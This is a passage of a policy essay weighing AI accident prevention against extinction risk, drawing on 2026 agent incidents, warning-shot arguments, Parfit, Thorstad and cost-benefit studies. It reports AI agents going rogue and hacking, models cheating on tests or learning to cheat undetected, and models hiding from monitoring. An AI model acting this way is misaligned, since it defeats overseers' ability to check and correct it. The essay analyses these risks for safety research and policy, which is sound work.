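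The agent incidents of 2026 served as a warning to politicians, though nobody died. On 15 September, ten House members from both parties wrote to the chamber's leaders calling the incidents "warning shots" and asking for swift legislation, according to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan House Lawmakers Call for Swift Action on AI Safeguards*. Three days earlier, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for slower development of the most advanced AI, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk also said they supported slowing down. President Trump replied that the government already had enough authority over AI companies and that restrictions could benefit China. He later announced plans for an AI czar and a task force, according to Boston 25 News' *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability*.

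Liu (2026), in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*, reports that senators at a 30 September hearing disagreed about whether slowing down would give China the lead. The hearing ended without agreement on what to do next, according to Krishnan (2026) in *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident*. The incidents quickly drew attention, and even some support for restraint from the companies, but the argument about China came up just as quickly.

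They also weaken the argument that only mass deaths can warn people. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne concede that a near-accident might be enough to bring about a ban. Preventing deaths removes the warning only if the event also stays hidden. In their 2030 story, the public might have reacted very differently if the developer had been required to announce that its AI had tried to destroy a city.

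### Accidents as material for engineers

Some people think accidents are useful mainly because engineers can study them. Governments already want aircraft to be safe, but investigators still learn things from crashes that nobody had worked out beforehand. On this view, small AI accidents would give researchers detailed, real failures to reproduce and correct. Some who hold it conclude that pausing AI development until it is safe would not work, because safety research can make only limited progress without AI systems in real use.

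Yudkowsky and Soares use similar examples to argue that AI companies cannot learn in this way. In 1967 a fire during a launch rehearsal killed the three Apollo 1 astronauts. Engineers concluded that it probably started at a wire with worn insulation, beside a leak-prone cooling pipe in a cabin full of pure oxygen. Six of the seven later missions that set out to land on the Moon succeeded. Yudkowsky and Soares say that when an AI misbehaves, by contrast, its developer cannot find the specific cause and instead retrains the system until the behaviour becomes rare.

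Events in 2026 have weakened that contrast. OpenAI traced much of its agents' behaviour to particular rewards in training, although Anthropic found no single root cause for its incidents. At the September hearing, Chris Painter, president of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, asked companies and the government to publish more about such incidents so that others could learn from them. Krishnan reports that several senators agreed.

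If accidents matter because engineers learn from them, however, deaths add very little to their value as evidence. Engineers can learn more from a near miss with complete records than from a disaster that destroyed the records. This view strongly supports investigating and publishing failures, but it gives no reason to allow deadly ones.

### The doomed climber

"AI Safety: A Climb to Armageddon?" (Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne, 2025) presents a separate argument that safety measures can make a disaster worse by postponing it. It begins with a rock climber who is certain to fall. Four feet above the ground, she asks you for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk will help her climb higher, but it won't prevent the fall. Without it she will break a few bones, but with it she may die, so you should refuse.

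They apply the same reasoning to AI:

1. A safety failure is certain to happen. They suggest counting any event that directly kills 10,000 people or more.
2. The more powerful AI is when it first fails, the worse we should expect the world to be.
3. Safety measures raise the level of power we should expect AI to have reached at its first failure.
4. We should not do something if we expect it to make things go worse.

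It follows that we should not adopt the safety measures. They present this as a puzzle, since each step looks reasonable but the conclusion does not, and ask readers which step is wrong.

Suppose an AI failure would kill 20,000 people if it happened in the next few years and 100 million if it happened decades from now. Without a certain safety measure, there is a 90% chance that the failure happens early and a 10% chance that it happens late, so the expected death toll is about 10 million. With the measure, early and late failure are equally likely, and the expected toll is about 50 million. The measure reduces the chance of an early disaster by 40 percentage points but makes the expected toll five times as high.

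The argument depends heavily on its first premise. If the measure also prevented some of the late failures for good, it would have to prevent about 40 of the 50 to do as well as no measure. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne doubt that safety could be so effective, because it depends on people and devices that sometimes fail, such as regulators, programmers and off switches. Near-perfect safety is also much harder to achieve than damage, just as the centre of a dartboard is much harder to hit than the board. If people use AI to improve safety, its power to protect and its power to harm may grow together, but sooner or later harm will be briefly ahead. The longer that takes, the worse the result, because AI will have become more powerful.

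If the chance of failure is 1 per cent every year, the total chance reaches about 63 per cent over a century and near certainty over a thousand years. But if the chance starts at 1 per cent and halves every year, the total never exceeds 2 per cent, however long people wait. Failure is therefore certain only if safety never gets permanently ahead of danger. That may be true, but the dartboard and Superman comparisons do not prove it.

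They admit that some measures weaken the second premise. Handles fixed to the rock would help the climber go higher, but she could also grab them as she fell, so a fall from higher up might do less damage. Similarly, an AI safety measure that prevented some failures and limited the damage from those that still happened could be worth having even if it let systems become more powerful.

The third premise is true of some measures and false of others. Cappelen and colleagues exempt checklists for aircraft maintenance and the sterilising of surgical instruments, because these do not obviously make anything more dangerous over time. Repairing a railway's AI signalling software is surely exempt for the same reason. Training a chatbot on people's ratings of its answers may not be exempt, because such training has arguably been crucial in making AI reliable enough to sell, as Sterri and Skjelbred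 (2025) note in *Automation and its Discontents*. Engineers who work towards a target for preventing mass deaths may do work of both kinds, and the climber argument applies only to the kind that is not exempt.

In an online discussion, readers of Cappelen and colleagues raised two further objections. The first was that many people worried about AI now want a halt to its development, which the climbing example does not fit. A halt would be more like persuading the climber to come down, and Cappelen and colleagues themselves list a ban on some kinds of AI research as a possible response to their argument. The second was that developers seem to be rushing ahead even where they know of no promising way to align their systems. Refusing the climber chalk achieves nothing if the climber would go just as high without it.

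The deepest problem with the argument is its focus on the first failure. In one example, a terrorist plans to blow up a village of 2,000 people, then a town of 30,000, then a city of 400,000, and you can save only the village. Saving the village makes the first attack much worse, because the first attack is then on the town, but you should obviously save it. Preventing an early disaster is harmful only if it would have made later ones less likely or less deadly.

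They reply that destroying the village might prompt the town to improve its defences, and that with AI nobody can be sure the final disaster will happen anyway. This is reasonable, but it makes their argument depend on people learning from disasters. Elsewhere in the article they are sceptical about that, because human and organisational limits might keep lessons from one incident from spreading fast enough. Delaying the first disaster saves lives if people learn little from disasters. If they learn a lot, the climber argument has the same strengths and weaknesses as the case for warning shots.

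### False assurance

Meeting a safety target could also make people more confident than they should be. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne suggest that if AI seems safe, it will attract more money, and developers will build dangerous systems sooner. *AI Survival Stories* similarly argues that researchers go on making systems more powerful while they remain safe, and that developers may give up a little control for a large gain in power.

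More use can also cancel out a lower accident rate. If engineers halve the number of deaths per million uses, and people respond to the better record by using AI three times as much, total deaths rise by half. The extra use may still be valuable enough to justify the additional deaths, as most people think it is for air travel.

Confidence can also be justified. If Waymo's cars injure fewer people than human drivers do, a city has a good reason to allow more of them. But it is a mistake to treat a good record on one danger as evidence about another, as BP did before the Texas City explosion when it took low injury rates as a sign that its refineries were safe from major accidents.

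The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh, replying to *AI Survival Stories*, gives an example from banking. Over decades of deregulation, banks held less and less cash in reserve. A bank that ran short could borrow from another, so shortages did not cause the kind of failure that would have led to stricter rules. Eventually reserves were so low that one shock could spread through the whole system. Central banks now use stress tests, which estimate how a bank would cope with a sudden shock, to find weaknesses before banks fail. If AI makes society fragile in the same gradual way, as in Kasirzadeh's accumulative type of risk, there may be few accidents to warn of the collapse, and a low accident count would not show that society was safe.

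There is less evidence from AI. At the September Senate hearing, Richard Blumenthal said a "morally binding" safety pledge promoted by the White House was unenforceable because companies could stop feeling bound by it. According to Krishnan, the White House and the industry prefer such voluntary commitments to strict legal liability. The president argued against stronger safeguards by saying that existing powers were sufficient. Anthropic's draft federal bill sets a high threshold for blocking a model and would also override some state laws.

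These cases show that weak safeguards can compete with strong ones, but targets for AI accidents are too new for anyone to have observed the public relaxing after companies met one. The 2026 incidents so far suggest the opposite, since companies with published safety frameworks disclosed the failures and calls for stricter rules grew. False assurance is a plausible danger, and regulators can reduce it with little effort by stating which dangers a target leaves out and publishing separate figures for systems that escape their controls.

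### May anyone let a disaster happen?

Even if the evidence showed that a smaller disaster would lower the chance of extinction, that would not settle the moral question of whether anyone may let people die for that reason.

Letting a smaller disaster happen in order to lower the chance of extinction would mean accepting deaths without knowing whether they would raise or lower that chance. Suppose a regulator could prevent an accident that would kill 10,000 people. With eight billion people alive, letting it happen would save lives on average if it lowered the chance of extinction by more than 1 in 800,000. A reduction that small may seem easy to achieve, but nobody could measure it or tell whether the chance had risen instead. The accident might lead to a ban, or it might speed up a race, as in Tan's model. If it raised the chance of extinction by 1 in 800,000, the expected loss would double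 to 20,000 deaths.

Vredenburgh raises an objection that does not depend on the numbers. She imagines a regulator who interprets the safety rules loosely because they believe only an accident will win support for a ban. This regulator intends the harm to have a political effect, and so seems to use the victims merely as a means of helping other people. The doctrine of double effect treats intended harm as harder to justify than harm that is only foreseen. Under this doctrine, a regulator who loosened the rules to promote economic growth would not be using anyone in this way, but would also not be aiming for an accident severe enough to bring about a ban and small enough to survive. Vredenburgh concludes that if officials respect this distinction, humanity's survival will depend largely on luck.

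In a reply to their critics, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne say they want people to work hard for a ban after an accident happens, which they call "accident leveraging", and that they never proposed causing accidents. They also deny that accident leveraging amounts to allowing accidents in the morally important sense, which normally applies to someone who is expected to help and knows they could have prevented the harm.

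This is a good defence of campaigners, who do not run AI systems and have no duty to prevent every failure, but it is less convincing for governments. The original article suggested that people who take accident leveraging seriously may have reason to prefer making companies pay for damage afterwards over requiring a licence beforehand, partly because making them pay afterwards is less likely to prevent accidents. The public expects legislators to prevent harm. If legislators chose the weaker rules for that reason, it would be hard to say that they had not allowed the accidents that followed.

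Sterri and Skjelbred doubt that it is permissible to raise the risk of serious accidents for the sake of a ban that might never come and might not be necessary. They propose instead using public anger over rapid job losses to AI, since governments and businesses generally treat automation as an acceptable way to impose losses on people. They accept that this is also ethically dubious, because it might mean letting workers suffer, and that it could lead to authoritarian government or war. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne reply that they know of no good example of labour unrest leading to a permanent ban on automation in any field, though they mention that New Jersey still forbids drivers to pump their own petrol under a law that grew partly out of worries about automation.

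Sterri and Skjelbred also raise a practical problem for any plan of this kind. People who did nothing to prevent an accident will struggle to persuade others when they use it to argue for safety. Supporters could divide the roles, with some letting the harm happen and others campaigning afterwards, but the plan would defeat itself if the public found out.

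## Whether to treat the two as one problem or two

A funder with a fixed budget for AI safety has to decide how much to spend on preventing deadly accidents and how much on preventing extinction. The split depends partly on how much worse extinction would be than a disaster with survivors, which philosophers have debated for decades.

### How much worse extinction would be

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He thought most people would say the bigger difference is between peace and the war with survivors, but he believed the difference between the two wars was "very much greater".

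If we count only deaths, Parfit was wrong, because with eight billion people alive, the war with survivors kills 7.92 billion and the war that kills everyone kills 80 million more. But he was thinking of the people who would come later. The Earth will stay habitable for at least a billion years and civilisation is only a few thousand years old, so the survivors might have nearly all of human history ahead of them. He pointed out that people with very different values could agree with him. Classical utilitarians, who want the greatest sum of happiness, would regret the loss of all the happy lives that people would have lived. People who care little about that sum might still regret the loss of the science, art and moral progress that later centuries would have produced.

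Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, asked 2,507 people in Britain and the United States to compare human extinction with a catastrophe that allowed recovery. The participants wanted to prevent extinction, but most did not find it uniquely bad. According to Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, 23 per cent found it uniquely bad at first, 50 per cent when prompted to consider the long-term consequences, and 77 per cent when asked to suppose that future life would be much better than life today. So people's answers depend a good deal on whether they are thinking about the future.

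Some philosophers reject Parfit's reason. On "person-affecting" views, an outcome can be bad only if it is bad for somebody, and nothing is bad for a person who never exists. *Can We Explain the Extinction Intuition* (Roberts, 2025) discusses a third child whom Roberts could have had but never did, and it is hard to say whom that harmed. If never having one happy child harms nobody, perhaps never having billions of them harms nobody either. Extinction would then be bad because of the people it killed, and the 80 million extra deaths would make the second gap about a hundredth the size of the first.

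Parfit argued against such views by considering a policy of using up the world's resources. The policy would affect who meets whom and when they have children, so after a few generations everybody alive might owe their existence to it. They could not complain that it had made them worse off, but most people still think it wrong to leave a ruined world behind. Parfit concluded that the objection must be about how many people live and how well, not about harm to particular people, but he admitted that he had not found an acceptable principle of this kind. Adding up happiness, for example, implies that a vast population with lives barely worth living would be better than a smaller, very happy one. Both sides' theories have serious problems, so a funder has some reason to give weight to each side.

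### How much future there is to lose

In *High Risk, Low Reward*, Thorstad accepts for the sake of argument that future people count, and asks how much value to expect from humanity's future. In his simplest model, every century of human life has the same value, v, and humanity has the same chance, r, of going extinct in each century. If humanity survives the present century, the expected value of this century and all later ones is v/r. At a risk of 20 per cent a century, that equals the value of five centuries.

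Halving this century's risk, from 20 to 10 per cent, therefore gives humanity an extra 10 per cent chance of five centuries, which is worth half a century. If the risk is 2 per cent, survival is worth 50 centuries, but halving the risk adds only one percentage point to the chance of survival, so the gain is again half a century. Whatever the risk is, removing a fraction f of it this century is worth f × v, where v is the value of one century of human life. Even removing all of it is worth only one century, which is a great deal but far less than the millions of centuries that Parfit's comparison suggests.

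The longer paper of the same name, *High risk, low reward*, uses more generous assumptions. If each century is worth more than the last by a constant amount, the gain is f × v/r, which at 20 per cent risk is at most five centuries. If every century is instead worth the same, cutting the risk by a tenth in every century for ever would be worth only five-ninths of a century at the same risk. In these models, a high risk makes preventing extinction less valuable because it shortens the expected future, whereas many people argue that a high risk makes preventing extinction urgent.

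Reducing the risk now would be worth far more if humanity is in a "time of perils", in which the risk is high but will fall to a very low level if people survive the next few centuries. If the risk fell to 0.1 per cent a century after this one, survival would be worth 1,000 centuries, and halving a 20 per cent risk now would be worth 100 centuries rather than half a century.

We can apply the same figures to Parfit's wars. If the survivors of the 99 per cent war take two centuries to recover, and we count those centuries as worth nothing, the second gap is a little less than twice the first at a constant risk of 20 per cent. If the risk falls to 0.1 per cent, the second gap is about 500 times as large as the first.

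Thorstad doubts that there is such a time of perils, but *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (Thorstad 2022) argues only that the case for one is too weak without an appeal to AI. AI may well be the strongest reason to believe in one. Yudkowsky hopes for a decisive act that stops anyone else from building a lethal AI, which would make the risk fall sharply and stay low. Carlsmith thinks every more capable system brings a new critical try, which is closer to a steady risk, though he expects each success to help with the next.

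Thorstad (2023) adds in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* that people often overestimate the benefits of reducing this risk by treating a cut in one century's risk as permanent, ignoring other dangers, or neglecting how populations change. For example, preventing extinction by AI achieves less if a pandemic would probably kill everyone a century later.

### What ordinary cost-benefit analysis supports

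Shulman and Thornley argue that governments can act without settling any of this. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least five billion people. Relying mostly on estimates by the philosopher Toby Ord, they put the chance that AI, engineered pandemics or nuclear war will cause one in the next century at 17 per cent or more. If the risk is the same in every decade, an average American has about a 1 per cent chance of dying this way in the next ten years, about ten times the chance of dying in a car crash.

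They then propose a package of measures that would cost the US government less than $400 billion over a decade. Most of the money would go to pandemic measures, and up to $10 billion to AI safety and governance. They assume that the package would lower the chance of a global catastrophe in that decade by 0.1 percentage points, which would save 181,500 American lives on average. At $7 million a life, the lowest value that the US Department of Transportation uses, the benefit is $1.27 trillion. It would still be worth $646 billion if it all came at the end of the decade and they discounted it by 7 per cent a year.

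The weak point is the 0.1-point reduction, which is their judgement, not a measurement. The package would not pay for itself if the true reduction were below about 0.06 points, but their best guess is 0.5 points, so there is some room for error. The AI part has more room, because at the same prices, spending $10 billion on it would pay for itself if it lowered the risk by about 1 in 65,000.

Economists have reached similar conclusions. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, estimates that avoiding a 1 per cent risk of death is worth about $100,000 to each person, more than a year's GDP per person. In most of Jones's scenarios, spending at least 1 per cent of GDP a year on AI risk is justified even if future generations are given no value.

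*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) goes further, finding that a planner would give up at least 10 per cent of consumption every year to avoid the risk of an AI catastrophe ("p(doom)" is slang for its probability). This holds even on the low estimates of Yann LeCun, an AI researcher known for his scepticism. The figure assumes the money would buy complete safety, which nobody can offer.

Shulman and Thornley's other claim bears more directly on whether there are two problems. They argue that a government using cost-benefit analysis would reduce existential risk almost as much as one that gave enormous weight to future generations. Their reasons are that many of the best measures for saving lives now are also among the best for preventing extinction, and that extra spending brings smaller and smaller gains.

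They name some exceptions. Refuges that help a few people survive and rebuild would protect humanity's future but save hardly anyone alive today. Preventing nuclear war would save many lives but do less to prevent extinction. Ord puts the chance of a full-scale nuclear war this century at 5 per cent and the chance of an existential catastrophe from nuclear war at 0.1 per cent. They think public money could pay for refuges if citizens wanted them for moral reasons. Five dollars a year from each American would raise $1.65 billion a year.

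Preventing extinction overlaps with preventing disasters that kill billions, but not with preventing a rail crash that kills 60 people. A cost-benefit analyst might recommend both better rail signals and AI safety research, though for unrelated reasons.

Voters may not want to spend as much as these calculations suggest. For *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) asked 251 Americans to rank eight issues. On average, preventing extinction came sixth, ahead of transport and car crashes but behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order. In another survey, the median American respondent put the chance of extinction this century at 5 per cent and thought it would have to be 30 per cent for preventing extinction to be the top priority. When the researchers used a comparison with a smaller disaster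 to lower that threshold, people's priorities hardly changed.

### The case for one field

In *What Is AI Safety?* (2025), Harding and Kirk-Giannini say "AI safety" should cover every research project that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI, from biased software to extinction. They contrast this view, which they call the Safety Conception, with the common practice of using the term mainly for catastrophes that future systems might cause. They also reject the idea that AI safety is a branch of safety engineering, because that would exclude work such as philosophical arguments about whether intelligent systems would tend to seek power.

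They argue that most technical safety research consists of experiments on current models and isn't specific to any scale of harm. For example, a language model can produce both hate speech and bomb-making instructions because it learned from text containing both.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini also think that a field limited to future catastrophes would be worse at reducing harm. Research on existing systems is much easier to do and to judge. If only future catastrophes counted, researchers would also have to claim that their results will carry over to later systems. Two papers could report the same experiments, and only the one that included that claim would count as AI safety. Companies could also talk about distant dangers while resisting rules on present ones. They advise AI companies not to keep separate "ethics" and "safety" teams, and funders to consider proposals that never mention catastrophe.

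This is a good argument about who belongs in the field, but a weaker guide to dividing a budget. Two identical experiments have the same results, but they help prevent extinction only if those results carry over, and a funder trying to prevent extinction needs to know whether they will. In reply to a similar worry, Harding and Kirk-Giannini say that research on catastrophes would still get priority in a broad field if it did more to reduce harm, though they suspect it would not. But how much harm it prevents depends partly on whether the loss of future generations counts as harm, so the broad definition doesn't settle the disagreement about Parfit's wars.

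Hendrycks and colleagues give a different reason for dealing with the risks together. They think ongoing harms, catastrophes and existential risks are intertwined. For example, competition might lead a company to spend less on security, and somebody might then steal its model and use it in an attack. Cyberattacks using AI could make war more likely, and war could lead to something worse. They add that people who ignore everyday harms may come to see them as normal. They therefore recommend broad measures as well as research aimed directly at preventing extinction.

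Their causal chains mostly involve competition, poor security and weakened institutions. A misread railway sensor doesn't appear in any of them, though it might be a symptom of a careless company. So their argument supports funding security, a better safety culture and regulation, but it doesn't apply equally to every measure that prevents accidents.

### The case for two

Critch began separating the two problems because of a confusion over words. In the interview in *The Need for Better Terminology in Discussing Existential Risks from AI*, he recalled that around 2015 and 2016 people who feared extinction used "AI safety" as a euphemism, because it was hard to talk about bad outcomes at all. By 2020 he had often heard people say that navigation for self-driving cars "is not really AI safety", which makes no sense if the words have their usual meaning. He wanted to reserve "safety" for preventing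 sudden, local harms and use "existential safety" for preserving humanity.

Critch also thought the work was different. He considered preventing harm that builds up among many systems and owners to be partly a matter of ethics, meaning principles that let many parties work together without harming each other. He therefore agrees with Harding and Kirk-Giannini that research on AI ethics matters more than many safety researchers suppose, although he draws the boundary differently.

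Critch's strongest argument is economic. A company can't sell a powerful AI system that doesn't do what its customers want, so he expects commercial pressure to solve that problem eventually. It's much less clear that anyone will profit from preventing harm caused by interactions between different people's systems. He added that solving the first problem would bring powerful systems into the economy sooner, leaving less time to work on the second. He and Krueger therefore want researchers to start on the second early.

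The argument may be too optimistic about the market. As Christiano pointed out, an assistant that mostly does what its users want will sell, so companies may stop well short of the reliability that a superintelligence would need. If so, part of the single-system problem will also need outside funding.

A related worry is that easier work will crowd out the work that matters most for extinction. Suppose a foundation receives two proposals. One team expects to cut a delivery robot's collisions by 30 per cent within 18 months. Another wants to study whether monitoring would catch a model that was good at hiding, and may have nothing to show after five years. If the foundation ranks proposals by measurable results, it will choose the robot project and make a similar choice the next year. After ten years it may have spent almost nothing on extinction, although nobody decided that extinction mattered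 less. Harding and Kirk-Giannini count it as an advantage that research on present systems is easier to judge, but this is also the cause of the problem.

Critics of talk about extinction have the opposite worry, that it distracts people from present harms. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) looked for evidence of this in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*. Investment in generative AI had risen nearly eightfold from its 2022 level, but they found no evidence that talk of extinction had caused the rise, and thought ChatGPT was a simpler explanation. They added that more investment could support both kinds of work. The claim that work on present harms crowds out work on extinction should meet the same standard. The foundation's choices illustrate how this could happen, but they are not evidence that it has.

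### Three examples

Two problems are not separable when progress on one affects the other, which could happen if they share causes, methods, institutions or budgets. The table compares three kinds of safety work with extinction prevention.

| Work | Causes in common | Methods in common | Institutions in common | Budgets in common |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding crashes in self-driving cars | Almost none | A few | Almost none | Almost none |
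| Screening models for help with pathogens | Many | Many | Most | Most |
| Reducing test-cheating in training | Probably many | Many, but some may hide the fault | Nearly all | Nearly all |

A self-driving car that fails to notice a parked police car isn't pursuing a goal of its own, and the failure can't spread around the world. Engineers judge the car's safety mainly by counting crashes, which doesn't work for extinction. Backup systems and good records would help any AI system, but engineers knew about those long before self-driving cars. Road regulators and insurers oversee the cars but have little say over the largest AI models, and the money for the cars comes mostly from passengers and car buyers. Alphabet owns both Waymo and Google DeepMind, so it could move money or engineers between the two problems, but otherwise the problems can be treated almost separately.

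Crash avoidance still matters. About 41,000 people a year die on American roads. Halving that number for one year would save as many people now alive, on average, as lowering the chance of extinction by about 1 in 400,000.

Screening models for help with pathogens is very different. It's meant to prevent misuse more than accidents, but the American state laws put both in one definition. Developers test whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, then restrict access, train the model to refuse, or monitor its users. Hendrycks and colleagues cite an estimate that 30,000 people already have the skills and equipment to create new pathogens, and they expect AI assistants to increase that number greatly. Someone who wanted to infect one city might start a pandemic, because attackers can't control how far a disease spreads. The same screening can therefore prevent an attack that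 kills 50 people and one that kills billions.

Shulman and Thornley's example of engineered pathogens shows how the value of one measure can depend on another. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance this decade that an engineered pathogen infects more than 1,000 people, and a 10 per cent chance that such an outbreak leads to an existential catastrophe. The total risk is 1 per cent. Safer research practices might halve the chance of an outbreak, and a network that looks for new pathogens in wastewater might halve the chance that an outbreak becomes an existential catastrophe. Either measure alone would remove half a percentage point, but adding the second would remove only another quarter of a point. Screening AI models, like safer research, would make an outbreak less likely, so good screening would lower the risk of extinction and also reduce the value of further work on pandemics.

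Some safeguards address only one of the two problems. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests guards against misuse by its users, but would not stop a misaligned system from designing a pathogen for its own purposes. Checks by companies that make DNA to order could obstruct both a malicious user and a misaligned AI, since the AI in Yudkowsky's story also has to order its materials from laboratories.

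The training experiments and the Hugging Face break-in suggest that the tendency to cheat on tests can do serious harm, even though it often looks harmless. Shulman and Thornley mention a mild case, in which a program paused Tetris forever so that it could not lose. The same companies, and often the same teams, would have to deal with both the minor and the serious cases.

Whether a target for reducing cheating helps prevent extinction depends on how developers meet it. In MacDiarmid's experiment at Anthropic, telling the model that cheating was acceptable removed most of the wider misbehaviour but almost none of the cheating, so the method would have missed a target of 90 per cent less cheating despite this success. A developer who punished every visible cheat might meet the target with a model that had learned to cheat undetected. The two problems cannot be separated, but progress on the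 smaller one could make the larger one easier or harder to solve. Companies will probably do some work to reduce cheating anyway, because customers dislike coding assistants that fake test results.

### Tests for a proposed milestone

A funder or engineer can use these arguments to examine a milestone before paying for it:

- Leave extinction out, as Shulman and Thornley do with future generations, and see whether the benefits to people now alive cover the cost. If they do, as they may for a better braking system, there's no need to claim that it also prevents extinction.
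- Write down the claim that connects the milestone to extinction, and the result that would prove it wrong. For screening, the claim might be that attacks of every size need the same early help from a model. If nobody can write such a claim, count only the accidents prevented.
- Repeat the calculation with Thorstad's short future, in which surviving this century is worth only five centuries. If the milestone is worth funding only when the future is worth a thousand, its supporters should explain why the risk will fall.
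- Find out who would pay for the work otherwise. On Critch's argument, money does most where no customer will pay, such as on harms that arise between different companies' systems.
- Look for the cheapest way to meet the milestone while leaving the danger in place, such as training a model to behave well only on the test. Then test the system in situations that the repair did not cover.
- Check whether the milestone covers one system or many. Testing models one at a time won't detect a harm that they cause together, so somebody else has to look for it.
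- List the safeguards already in place against the same danger. If one of them has halved the risk, a new measure that halves it again is worth half as much as it would have been alone.
- Ask what the same people would work on instead. A funder who cares about extinction can set aside part of the budget, before any proposals arrive, for research that may show no measurable result within the period of a grant.
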